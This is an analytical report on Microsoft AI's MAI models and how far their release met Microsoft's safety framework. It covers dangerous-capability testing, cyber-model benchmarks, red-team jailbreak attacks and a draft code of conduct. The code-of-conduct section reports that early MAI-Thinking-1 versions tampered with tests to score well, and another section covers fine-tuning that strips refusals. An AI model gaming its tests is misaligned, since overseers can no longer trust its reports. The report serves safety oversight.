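Microsoft AI compared its model with rivals using the scores their developers reported for these coding and science tests, and those developers may have given their models better tools. On Terminal-Bench, Microsoft AI gave its own model only a basic command tool and hadn't trained it on that kind of task. Better tools might raise the score, but it would have to rise a lot to reach the frontier. On the published evidence, the model showed no frontier capability in the 2025 sense.

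#### Would the 2025 version have required the screen?

The old trigger depended on a team's aims, so the scores don't settle whether it applied to MAI-Thinking-1. Under a strict reading, it didn't. Microsoft AI presented the model as one of the strongest *of its size* and concedes in the paper that it "does not lead the field". A team that sets out to build an efficient medium-sized model isn't necessarily trying to beat the largest ones.

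A broader reading considers what Microsoft AI was optimising for. When it chose the pre-training data, it gave 85% of the weight in its target to coding, science and mathematics, which are all on the framework's list of abilities. It introduces its software engineering work as "training a frontier model". It also designed its reinforcement-learning runs to keep improving the model over thousands of steps, so it couldn't have known at the start exactly how capable the model would become. An expectation that the model *may* reach the frontier was enough to trigger the screen.

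The broader reading is more convincing because the screen is meant to give early warning, and the company has to decide whether to run it before seeing the results. Under that reading, the same rule would have required the screen and, given these scores, exempted the model from the deeper assessment.

The question is partly hypothetical because Microsoft replaced the 2025 version about four months before the launch. Microsoft AI says the books and journals in its pre-training data have a cut-off of March 2026, which suggests that it trained the final base model mostly or entirely after the change. But some of the reasoning work began on earlier base models and may have started under the old rule.

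Under the 2026 version, whether Microsoft has to screen a model depends mainly on frontier laws. MAI-Thinking-1's estimated training compute is close to the EU threshold but more likely below it. Its published scores don't strongly suggest that it meets the EU's capability test either, because it doesn't consistently match the most advanced models. If Microsoft did have to run the screen, it would probably have found no frontier capabilities, at least under the old definition. So the public evidence doesn't show that Microsoft broke its framework by leaving out the dangerous-capability evaluations.

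It does expose a weakness in the design, because the old definition compares a model with its rivals even though the risk levels describe what the model could help someone do. If the best models of 2026 could give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack, a model slightly behind them might be able to as well, but the screen would not send it on for further assessment.

The framework makes comparison with available models part of the deeper assessment, so a model's being behind the frontier doesn't explain why evaluators should skip that assessment. Microsoft could still reasonably argue that releasing MAI-Thinking-1 adds little risk. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged it roughly on par with DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone could already download. The newer DeepSeek V4, also available with open weights, beat it on every benchmark for which the paper gives both scores.

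### A long paper and a thin model card

The model card is the document a customer is most likely to open first, and it contains very little. Microsoft left six headings unfilled:

- training time
- output formats
- supported languages
- additional assets
- acceptable use policy
- public data summary

The stock entry about what "the provider" hasn't supplied probably comes from a template for other companies' models, but the provider here is Microsoft. Apart from its reference to the technical paper, the card's only sentence on safety is about serving people.

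The last two gaps matter most. Because the card has no acceptable use policy, customers have to look elsewhere to learn which uses Microsoft prohibits. The card for MAI-Image-2.5, which Microsoft launched the same day, does link to the data summary that EU law requires. The MAI-Thinking-1 card still describes the private preview, so Microsoft may have published a summary or a fuller card since.

The card and the paper also give different training cut-offs. The card gives July 2025, while the paper lists four dates, from June 2025 for code to March 2026 for books and journals. Evaluators need the right dates to judge whether a model could have seen a benchmark's answers during training. The descriptions of the coding training differ too. The card attributes the model's coding ability to more than 8 million practice environments, while the paper lists 265,617 verified environments built from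 real software projects, plus an unspecified number of synthetic ones. The larger figure may include tasks unrelated to software.

The paper is much better, because outsiders can use it to estimate the training compute, see how the safety reward works and find out what the red team left out. Microsoft AI deserves credit for stating plainly that it hadn't included dangerous-capability evaluations. But it didn't say whether Microsoft had screened the model, even though it gave details as minor as the type of diesel in the data centre's backup generators. A scope statement and a screening result, two of the six items a reader should look for, would have been enough to explain why the others were missing.

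### What customer fine-tuning changes

Microsoft launched a service called Frontier Tuning alongside the new models. Customers build practice environments from their own work, and reinforcement learning adapts a model to those environments. The Decoder reports that developers can fine-tune the MAI models' weights for the first time. In Microsoft's own test, a version tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently.

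As with Phi, fine-tuning for harmless purposes could weaken MAI-Thinking-1's refusals. The model learned to refuse under a reward that gave unsafe answers the minimum score, but a customer's reward might measure only whether a spreadsheet balances. During the final round of safety training, Microsoft AI had to include some science and coding problems because the model's reasoning slowly got worse without them. Refusals might fade in the same way during long training on office work.

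Fine-tuning can also add skill. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on an artificial test of finding and copying items in long texts. Microsoft AI then trained a much smaller model from the same family on just 1,000 examples of that task, and it scored over 90%. Finding a software vulnerability is much harder than copying text, but the result shows that an untuned model's score can be a poor predictor of a tuned model's performance.

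Microsoft promises to repeat the deeper assessment after material changes to a model, including the ability to fine-tune it. Read literally, that rule doesn't apply here, because there is no public sign that MAI-Thinking-1 had a deeper assessment in the first place. If customers could fine-tune the model from launch, the ability wasn't a change either. The one-third rule doesn't cover customers' fine-tuning, only Microsoft's, and few customers would use close to that much compute.

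The reason behind the rule still applies, because customers who can retrain a model can remove the refusals that Microsoft relied on when it judged the model safe to offer. If customers train the model in Foundry, Microsoft can check their tasks, test the tuned model before deployment and keep filters around it. If they receive the weights under the licences that The Indian Express described, Microsoft loses most of that control. The safest basis for a decision is then a test of what the model can do after someone has deliberately trained it to cause harm, which Microsoft AI left out of its evaluations.

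## The coding and cybersecurity models

Microsoft AI left dangerous-capability evaluations out of MAI-Thinking-1's release, but Microsoft's AI Red Team did test MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, one of the small models derived from it, for cyber capabilities. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released on 27 July 2026, looks for software vulnerabilities, confirms that they are real and writes patches. Many attacks begin with the first two steps, so the model comes much closer than Phi or the image models to offensive cyberoperations, one of the framework's tracked capabilities.

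Microsoft made MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by fine-tuning MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model of the same size (137 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active). Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes the added security training, which covered preparing code repositories, scanning them, generating proofs of concept and writing patches. A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, often by crashing the program. Defenders use it to weed out false alarms, but attackers can also develop it into an exploit that gives them control over someone's machine.

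The model runs only inside MDASH, Microsoft's vulnerability-scanning system, and Microsoft reviews and approves each customer. The model's card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), rules out any use except defensive work within MDASH. Microsoft also trained the model to "forget" material that could help with weapons, violence or harm to children. This goes further than teaching a model to refuse, because it is meant to remove the knowledge itself. But Microsoft reports no test of how much the model forgot, or of whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

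### What the AI Red Team did

The red team worked with the developers on how cautious the model should be. Once training was complete, it began an assessment in four parts:

1. It ran benchmarks on malware generation, finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing exploits from start to finish, and long tasks that need planning.
2. An automated system attacked the model's safeguards, adapting its approach as it went and drawing on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations.
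3. Microsoft's security experts tried to draw out the model's full abilities by hand, and placed it in realistic workflows to see whether several harmless-looking outputs could add up to something worse.
4. An independent third party carried out its own assessment and found nothing of critical severity.

The benchmarks ran on a network isolated from production systems and the internet, a sensible precaution for a model with hacking skills. The Indian Express describes a wider "cybersecurity reckoning" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

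This plan is better than anything Microsoft has described for its other in-house models, but the published results are much less detailed. Microsoft gives no success rate for the automated attacks, although Microsoft AI published such rates for MAI-Thinking-1. The rate matters because even one success in a thousand would mean a thousand successful jailbreaks in a million conversations.

In the third party's result, "critical" is a severity grade that security testers give to individual flaws, and it is unrelated to the critical risk level in Microsoft's framework. The testers may have found flaws one grade lower. Microsoft doesn't name the testers or say how long they had or whether they could test the model with its refusals removed.

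Microsoft says it set the model to err on the side of refusing, so the model may turn down legitimate requests from defenders. The company expects to adjust this with experience.

### Why a weak model can help a strong system

For most of the published scores, Microsoft ran the model alone with a simple command-line tool, but for CyberGym it ran the whole of MDASH.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Set-up | Score |
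|---|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications | Model alone | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Threat intelligence and malware analysis | Model alone | 0.553 and 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The full pipeline of an automated security system | Model alone | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Turning known flaws into working exploits for kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | Model alone | 0 in all three categories |
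| CyberGym | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95%, up from 88.4% |

In the CyberGym test, the system gets a description of a vulnerability and the unpatched code, and has to produce a working proof of concept. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) points out that the test doesn't measure whether the system could find the flaw without the description, or whether its patches work.

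#### The jump from 88.4% to 95.95%

Most of this improvement seems to come from a change in scoring. When they launched the model, Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, claimed a 12-point lead over Anthropic's Mythos. In August, Suleyman and Gallot removed that number and explained that CyberGym results can be scored in three ways:

| Scoring rule | What counts as success | MDASH with the new model |
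|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input that crashes the program through any flaw | 96% |
| Target | At least one candidate input triggers the known vulnerability | 90.4% |
| Final submission | The one input the system chooses triggers the known vulnerability | 86.3% |

The older 88.4% was MDASH's entry on the public leaderboard in May. The Hacker News contrasts it with a June result of 96.55%, which counted any crash. If the May entry used the target rule, the comparable scores rose from 88.4% to 90.4% on target vulnerabilities and fell from 96.55% to 95.95% on any crash. CyberGym has more than 1,500 tasks, so each score has a standard error between half a point and one point. The rise would then be a small gain, and the fall could easily be chance.

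So the new model probably left MDASH about as good as before. The model is still useful if it halves the cost, as Microsoft claims. But Microsoft hasn't published the token use or the number of calls behind the claim, so outsiders can't check it.

#### How the small model contributes

Microsoft could put a small model with several poor scores into MDASH without making the system worse, partly because the system divides the work between models. Microsoft designed the small model to handle up to 90% of the tasks and sends the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Much of the work in scanning a large codebase is routine, such as reading functions and sorting reports.

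Cheap models can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true gain is smaller. Normally someone would have to work out which of the ten answers was right, but here the system only has to run each input and see whether the program crashes. MDASH also has more than a hundred specialised agents that break the work into steps and check one another's findings. "The model is one input, the system around it is the product," said Taesoo Kim, Microsoft's vice president of agentic security, in a remark quoted by The Hacker News.

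### Setting the results against the cyber thresholds

A medium cyber rating covers no more than simple phishing and planning, while a high rating covers meaningful help with highly destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains.

On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash seems to belong below the high level. It couldn't turn any known flaw in ExploitGym into a working exploit, which is a necessary step in building an exploit chain. But it did exploit some real web vulnerabilities in CVEBench, which goes beyond planning, so it doesn't fit the medium description well either.

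The ExploitGym zeros may understate the model's abilities, though, because it may have refused some or all of the tasks. Microsoft tested the release version, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks, and a refusal scores the same as a failure. The CVEBench result shows only that the model doesn't refuse every offensive task. Microsoft also says in the card that the model may support higher scores on these benchmarks when it works with other models inside MDASH.

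The most important missing result is how well the whole system exploits vulnerabilities. Microsoft published the system's score on reproducing them, but tested exploitation only with the model by itself. A real attacker is unlikely to use the model in that weak set-up. Someone who took over an approved customer's account would have all of MDASH, with its monitoring and other controls still in place. An attacker who stole the weights could train away the refusals, build their own tools and add a stronger model for the hard parts. The red team's hands-on work may have covered both cases, but Microsoft gives no results from it.

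The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* observes that Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for complex reasoning. Customers use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash together with GPT-5.4, but neither company has clearly taken responsibility for rating the combination. OpenAI assesses GPT-5.4 under its own rules, and Microsoft's framework covers the models that Microsoft develops.

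The Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. Some members set a higher threshold. Amazon's, for example, is met only if a model can help a moderately skilled person both find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. MDASH is built to find such vulnerabilities. The public evidence on automated exploitation is mixed, because the model on its own exploited some web vulnerabilities in CVEBench but scored zero throughout ExploitGym.

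#### "Leading indicators" without a risk level

The red team's tests of malware generation and exploit development belong in the framework's second stage, the deeper capability assessment, because the first screen, the leading indicator assessment, uses only general benchmarks. This is so although Microsoft describes the red team's benchmarks as "leading indicators of cyber capability", which resembles the first screen's name. The expert elicitation and outside testing fit the second stage too.

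The card omits the last step, a rating of low, medium, high or critical. Readers can infer that specialists tested the model's cyber abilities before release and that Microsoft took the risk seriously, but not whether Microsoft formally applied the framework or what rating the model would have received. The restricted access doesn't answer either question. The framework lists a limited release to trusted users as one way to bring a high-risk model down to medium, but in the card Microsoft attributes the restriction to the dual-use nature of advanced cyber capabilities and doesn't mention a risk level.

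The framework probably didn't require any of this testing. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash comes from a version of MAI-Thinking-1 that predates that model's reinforcement learning, so it inherited roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. With 5 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 100 trillion more tokens to reach the EU threshold. If so, Microsoft chose to run its most relevant published safety test on a model outside the framework's scope.

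### MAI-Code-1-Flash and its update

MAI-Code-1-Flash came out on 2 June 2026, the same day as MAI-Thinking-1. It has about one seventh as many active parameters, yet Microsoft's scores for the two models are close:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 84.2 | 84.6 |

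Better tools explain part of this. Microsoft trained and tested the coding model with the same GitHub Copilot software that customers use, whereas MAI-Thinking-1 had only a basic command tool on Terminal-Bench. Still, the table shows that a model's active size can be a poor guide to its skill in the areas the framework's screen would measure.

The smaller model was also released in the EU first. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives 2 June as the model's EU release date and describes MAI-Thinking-1 as "coming soon to the EU". For a time, EU law could therefore apply to MAI-Code-1-Flash but not to MAI-Thinking-1, the model it came from.

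In the MAI-Code-1-Flash card, Microsoft names three sets of security tests (CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo) but gives no results. Microsoft says they check whether the model withstands security threats, avoids introducing vulnerabilities and follows secure coding standards. Like the CyberSecEval tests of MAI-Thinking-1, they don't measure how much the model could help someone break into a system.

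Microsoft ran further safety tests through the production service, with classifiers and filters switched on. Good results in these tests would show that Copilot users are unlikely to get harmful output, but the framework's pre-mitigation score depends on what the model can do without the filters. The exploit tests of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash had the opposite problem, because they left out the surrounding system.

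Ten weeks later, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scored 62.9% on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 51.7% for its predecessor. It could also take images as input. Microsoft repeated its earlier description of the safety evaluations word for word, so the card mentions no safety test that uses images. The omission matters because the Phi team's vision model failed safety tests more often when they included an image.

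### MAI Code 2 and the autonomy threshold

At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced a coding model that it said was close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a cybersecurity model that it said beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark. A search found no model card for either, and no figures for their size or training compute, though Microsoft may have published them elsewhere. The estimates for MAI-Thinking-1 may not help much, because in October Microsoft had disclosed the pre-training of a newer base model, MAI-Base-2. If the new models are built on it, their training compute could be far higher.

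IlSoftware.it's *MAI Code 2 e Flash* gives the average coding scores, and IT之家's *微软性价比最高编程 AI 模型* (2026) gives the costs. All the figures are Microsoft's own.

| Model | Average coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $6.306 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $0.761 |
| MAI Code 2 | 63.2% | $0.309 |

According to Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft ran three of the four tests on its own platform and took the fourth from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its cost comparison also used a promotional 50% discount. Without the discount, MAI Code 2 would cost about 81% as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, rather than the 40% Microsoft advertises.

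The smaller MAI Code 2 Flash averaged 61.0% on three tests, ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 55.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 53.9%. MAI Code 2 was scored on a different set of tests, so Flash's score doesn't show that it is nearly as good as the larger model.

Both models are much more widely available than the cybersecurity models. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that both are generally available on GitHub, and Exame adds that Flash is included in the free and student plans.

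#### Is this high autonomy?

A model reaches the framework's high level for autonomy if it completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or if it does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. An average benchmark score of 63.2% falls short of a vast majority, but benchmark designers pick hard tasks, so a model with that score might still complete nearly all the work that programmers ordinarily give it.

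The average also doesn't show how long the tasks would take a person. Success on long projects depends heavily on whether the model can detect its own mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps, each as hard as an average benchmark task, and the model has to get all ten right. With the same benchmark score, it would finish about 1% of such projects if it had one attempt per step, but about 60% if it detected every failure and could make up to three independent attempts at each step.

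Microsoft told customers that it had tuned MAI Code 2 for everyday business programming, not for scientific research or very long autonomous work. This makes it less likely that the model is anywhere near the critical level, which requires fully automated AI research, though a model can have abilities that its developers didn't aim for.

The company's claims therefore don't show that MAI Code 2 has reached the high level, but they make it hard to justify skipping the test. Microsoft advertises the model as having 96% of Opus 5.5's performance, so if Opus 5.5 would rate high on Microsoft's scale, evaluators would have to look closely at MAI Code 2 too. A suitable test would use tasks that human experts had timed, give the model good tools, and report its success rate at each task length.

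Customised versions would also need some attention, because a test of the general model could miss skills that tuning adds. The tuning may be for a legitimate use. On Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* product page, for example, a mobile network operator reports that its own version of Code 2 Flash beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of 5G networks.

### MAI Cyber 2 Flash

The argument that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is fairly weak by itself may not apply to its successor. IT之家 reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash completed 92.3% of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and attributes the score to the model rather than to MDASH. This benchmark covers more of the process than the original CyberGym. *CyberGym-E2E* explains that the agent has to discover the vulnerability, produce a proof of concept and write the patch.

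Microsoft rightly excluded 92 tasks that overlapped with the sources of its training data and counted the other 813. On those, its model led Astra by six or seven tasks, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 1.4 percentage points. Astra also had only half the reasoning budget, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026). It would be fairer to say that Microsoft's model was roughly level with Astra, on terms that favoured Microsoft, than that it "beats" Astra.

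Roughly equal performance is enough for a risk assessment. Microsoft says the model costs under 2% as much as Astra per task, so a user could run it fifty times for the price of one Astra run. The extra attempts help a lot in work where a machine can check each one. On WebExploitBench, another security test, the model scored 40.4%, against 38.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber. The name suggests that the benchmark tests attacks on web applications. If so, the model can both find flaws and exploit some of them.

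These figures make a high cyber rating before safeguards a real possibility, though the evidence doesn't show that the model would receive one. The framework's example of high-risk help is finding new zero-day exploit chains, and Microsoft advertises its model as finding vulnerabilities about as well as one of OpenAI's strongest. But CyberGym-E2E uses real-world vulnerabilities that are already known, so success on it doesn't prove that the model can find undiscovered flaws in well-defended software or chain several of them together. The published scores also don't show how much the model would help a person with little skill.

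Microsoft will again keep the model inside its own security products, which reduces the risk considerably. From mid-December, the new model will automatically replace the existing one for eligible customers who use MDASH's MAI profile. The card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is dated the day of that model's release, so Microsoft may publish the new model's card when the rollout starts. The first thing to look for in that card is an ExploitGym score, ideally from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

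## The 2025 agreement with OpenAI and the superintelligence team

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted the models Microsoft could build for itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and capped the compute it could use to train a model. Suleyman told them this was a "big limitation". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

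Other accounts describe the restriction slightly differently. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, while TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says it was barred from doing so without OpenAI. On either account, Suleyman's division couldn't try to build AGI alone. A search found no figure for the compute cap, so it is hard to know how much the cap limited Microsoft in practice.

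The restrictions may also help explain Suleyman's "off-frontier" strategy. In April 2025 he presented it as a way to save money, which may have been his real view, but Microsoft had by then also given up the right to pursue AGI by itself.

Microsoft wrote the 2025 version of its framework under the same contract. In it, the company promised to screen any model that a team was optimising for frontier capabilities. That promise may have seemed easy to make while Microsoft wasn't free to pursue AGI. The contract changed in October 2025 and Microsoft dropped the promise in February 2026, so the company was both free to pursue AGI and bound by the promise for about four months at most.

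### The October 2025 terms

Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced the new agreement on 28 October 2025, in matching posts. These terms matter most for Microsoft's own models:

- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim.
- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before that declaration, its models are subject to compute thresholds.
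- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

The 2025 agreement left Microsoft and OpenAI freer to compete with each other. They remained close business partners, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

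The panel ended OpenAI's sole power to decide when it had reached AGI, a power that had given it a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce AGI early, based on one impressive model.

The phrase about guardrails is the only explicit safety condition among these terms, and it concerns OpenAI's models after AGI, not models that Microsoft trains from scratch. In their announcements, the companies don't define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they are appropriate.

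#### Changes since then

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in a later joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI has achieved it were unchanged. Lushbinary, a software vendor's blog and a weak source, reports that a further renegotiation in April 2026 ended exclusivity and revenue sharing. It says this change gave Microsoft the contractual freedom to build its own models from scratch, but that can't be quite right, because the October agreement had already allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently.

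Under the October terms, the revenue-sharing agreement lasts until the panel verifies AGI. If revenue sharing has already ended, the panel's verdict is less important because it no longer determines how long the payments continue.

#### What the compute thresholds are for

The contract's compute thresholds limit how far Microsoft can go with OpenAI's technology, which protects OpenAI from a customer that might use OpenAI's own inventions to overtake it. The frontier laws have somewhat similar thresholds, but use them to identify models that may be dangerous.

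The contract sets compute thresholds only for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's intellectual property, so it doesn't limit the size of a model built without it. A safety limit would apply to a dangerous model regardless of who invented its methods. The thresholds also apply only before OpenAI declares AGI, so they would stop applying just as the most capable models arrived.

The companies haven't given figures for the thresholds, which they describe as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". That could refer to the total operations in a training run or to the size of the computing cluster. MAI-Thinking-1 was probably far below the thresholds on either reading, with an estimated $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 8,192 chips.

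It may also be hard to tell which models the thresholds cover. Microsoft AI's policy against distillation gives it a good argument that the MAI models don't copy OpenAI's. But Fortune reports that OpenAI still has to share many of its research techniques with Microsoft, so a model trained without any text written by GPT could still depend on a training method from OpenAI.

The expert panel doesn't assess danger either. Its task is to check OpenAI's declaration of AGI, and Fortune summarises OpenAI's public definition of AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. A model could be poor at most office work and still give a trained biologist meaningful help with a new pathogen, which would be high risk or worse under Microsoft's framework. The panel would have no reason to look at that model. Neither company describes a similar check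 on a Microsoft model.

### The superintelligence team

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the agreement gave it new freedom, Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Suleyman would lead it and that Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, would shift his focus to the new work along with other core leaders and researchers. The team was therefore largely made up of people already at Microsoft AI.

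The founding essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), describes AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) defines "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman's term, as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to" humanity. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft hopes for advances in fields such as medicine and materials science.

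The most concrete part of the idea is a preference for narrow systems. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) argues for "domain-specific superintelligence" over a system that can endlessly improve itself and pursue unchecked whatever purpose it arrives at.

The argument has some force for loss of control. A system that only proposes new battery materials has few opportunities to copy itself or resist shutdown, and people can check its proposals in a laboratory before acting on them. The argument is much weaker for misuse. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash comes closer than Microsoft's general-purpose models to one of the framework's tracked capabilities because it is about as domain-specific as a language model gets. A narrow system that was very good at designing proteins could pose an even greater risk of misuse.

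Microsoft's later work also hasn't stayed narrow, since MAI-Thinking-1 handles science, coding and business tasks.

Suleyman's later ambitions are hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had told the press at the launch. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". Five months later, Suleyman said Microsoft had to deliver "the absolute frontier". A lab could do both if human control didn't reduce capability, but then the earlier promise would have been empty. Otherwise, the team will at some point have to choose between control and capability, and it is unclear from either statement how it would do so.

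Early reactions were mixed. The user who shared the founding essay on the forum LessWrong, in *towards humanist superintelligence*, expected accusations of "safety washing" (talking about safety for appearances) but thought the essay was an honest attempt to deal with the future. A more sceptical commenter warned that a slogan about humans mattering more than AI could become an excuse to dismiss every ethical question about how people treat digital minds.

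### Public promises about safety

Microsoft and Suleyman have made several promises that bear on the team's work. The oldest, which predates the MAI models, was part of a set of voluntary commitments Microsoft made in July 2023 and concerns "highly capable foundation models" that the company might train itself in future (Microsoft, 2023). Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* paraphrases Suleyman's promise to stop work on dangerous systems. The last row comes from Microsoft AI's draft Code of Conduct, as summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI*.

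| Date | Who made it | Promise | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Microsoft | Red teaming by independent outside experts before release, including "testing of dangerous capabilities" | Voluntary commitment by the company |
| February 2025, kept in 2026 | Microsoft, in the framework | To "pause development and deployment" if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Company policy; Microsoft judges when it applies |
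| November 2025 | Suleyman | Superintelligence "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity" | No; a statement of aims |
| 6 November 2025 | Suleyman, quoted by Albergotti | "We cannot just accelerate at all costs" | No; a remark in an interview |
| Around the team's launch | Suleyman, as reported by Open Magazine | To stop if the systems endanger humanity | No; a personal promise, reported second-hand |
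| 14 September 2026 | Microsoft AI, as reported by TecnoAndroid | Not to release a model that people can't interrupt, correct or shut down | Not yet; a draft meant to guide development from 2027 |

The framework's pause clause is more useful to an outsider than Suleyman's more striking promise to stop, because the clause is company policy and would survive his departure. California's frontier law requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but only if they have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. MAI-Thinking-1 was well below that threshold.

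#### The 2023 promise and MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's July 2023 promise covers new and highly capable models that the company trains itself, whatever their compute, and it explicitly includes dangerous capabilities. This is awkward for Microsoft because Microsoft AI left structured dangerous-capability evaluations out of MAI-Thinking-1's release.

Microsoft has two possible defences. Outside vendors tested MAI-Thinking-1 before release for the misuse of code, among other things, and the company could count that as testing a dangerous capability. It could also argue that the model isn't "highly capable" because it is some way behind the leaders of 2026. The second argument seems weaker, because GPT-4 was the best model available when Microsoft made the promise, and MAI-Thinking-1 is well beyond GPT-4 in mathematics and coding. If "highly capable" always means close to the current best, Microsoft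 can skip outside tests in 2026 for a model that would have alarmed people in 2023.

Based on the public evidence, Microsoft probably complied with its framework when it released MAI-Thinking-1 but did not fully meet its older promise, as that promise is most naturally read. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash fits the promise much better because an independent third party carried out its own assessment.

In 2023, Microsoft also promised to share summarised results with "key stakeholders", who needn't include the public. Governments or business partners may therefore have seen results that Microsoft hasn't published.

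### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI opened its Humanist AI Code of Conduct for consultation on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long. The Code mainly describes how a model should behave, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework is a procedure for the company's staff.

Recent events shaped the draft Code of Conduct. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes Microsoft as saying that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste". Suleyman called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview, which The Indian Express carried as *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. He described the Code as a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's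 future models.

#### What a model must do

The basic rules are that models accept interruption, correction and shutdown and stay within their authorised scope. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a close reading by a consultant, picks out several more specific ones:

- Before a model works by itself, it needs an agreed stopping condition. Once it reaches that point, it may not continue or restart without new authorisation.
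- A model must tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them.
- Text in files, web pages, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems has no authority by default. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.
- If a model can complete its task only by meaningfully violating the Code, it must fail the task.

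The last rule addresses behaviour like that Microsoft AI saw when training MAI-Thinking-1, whose early versions sometimes tampered with tests to score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards success, so a developer must counter that pressure to produce a model that accepts failure. The rule also depends on the word "meaningfully", and during a long task the model itself will usually be the first to judge whether a shortcut breaks the Code meaningfully or only slightly.

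Models must also communicate in ways that people can understand, which TecnoAndroid says covers both their chain-of-thought and their exchanges with other AI agents. The reasoning behind the rule is that people can't supervise what they can't read. But Microsoft had removed chain-of-thought monitoring from its framework seven months earlier. If the Code takes effect as drafted, Microsoft will have promised to keep its models' reasoning readable, with no commitment in the framework to monitor it.

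Under some of the rules, a model must not claim to be conscious or to have feelings, and it should discourage users from becoming emotionally dependent on it. Microsoft AI rejects legal personhood, rights and welfare for AI systems, which is roughly the position the sceptic on LessWrong had feared.

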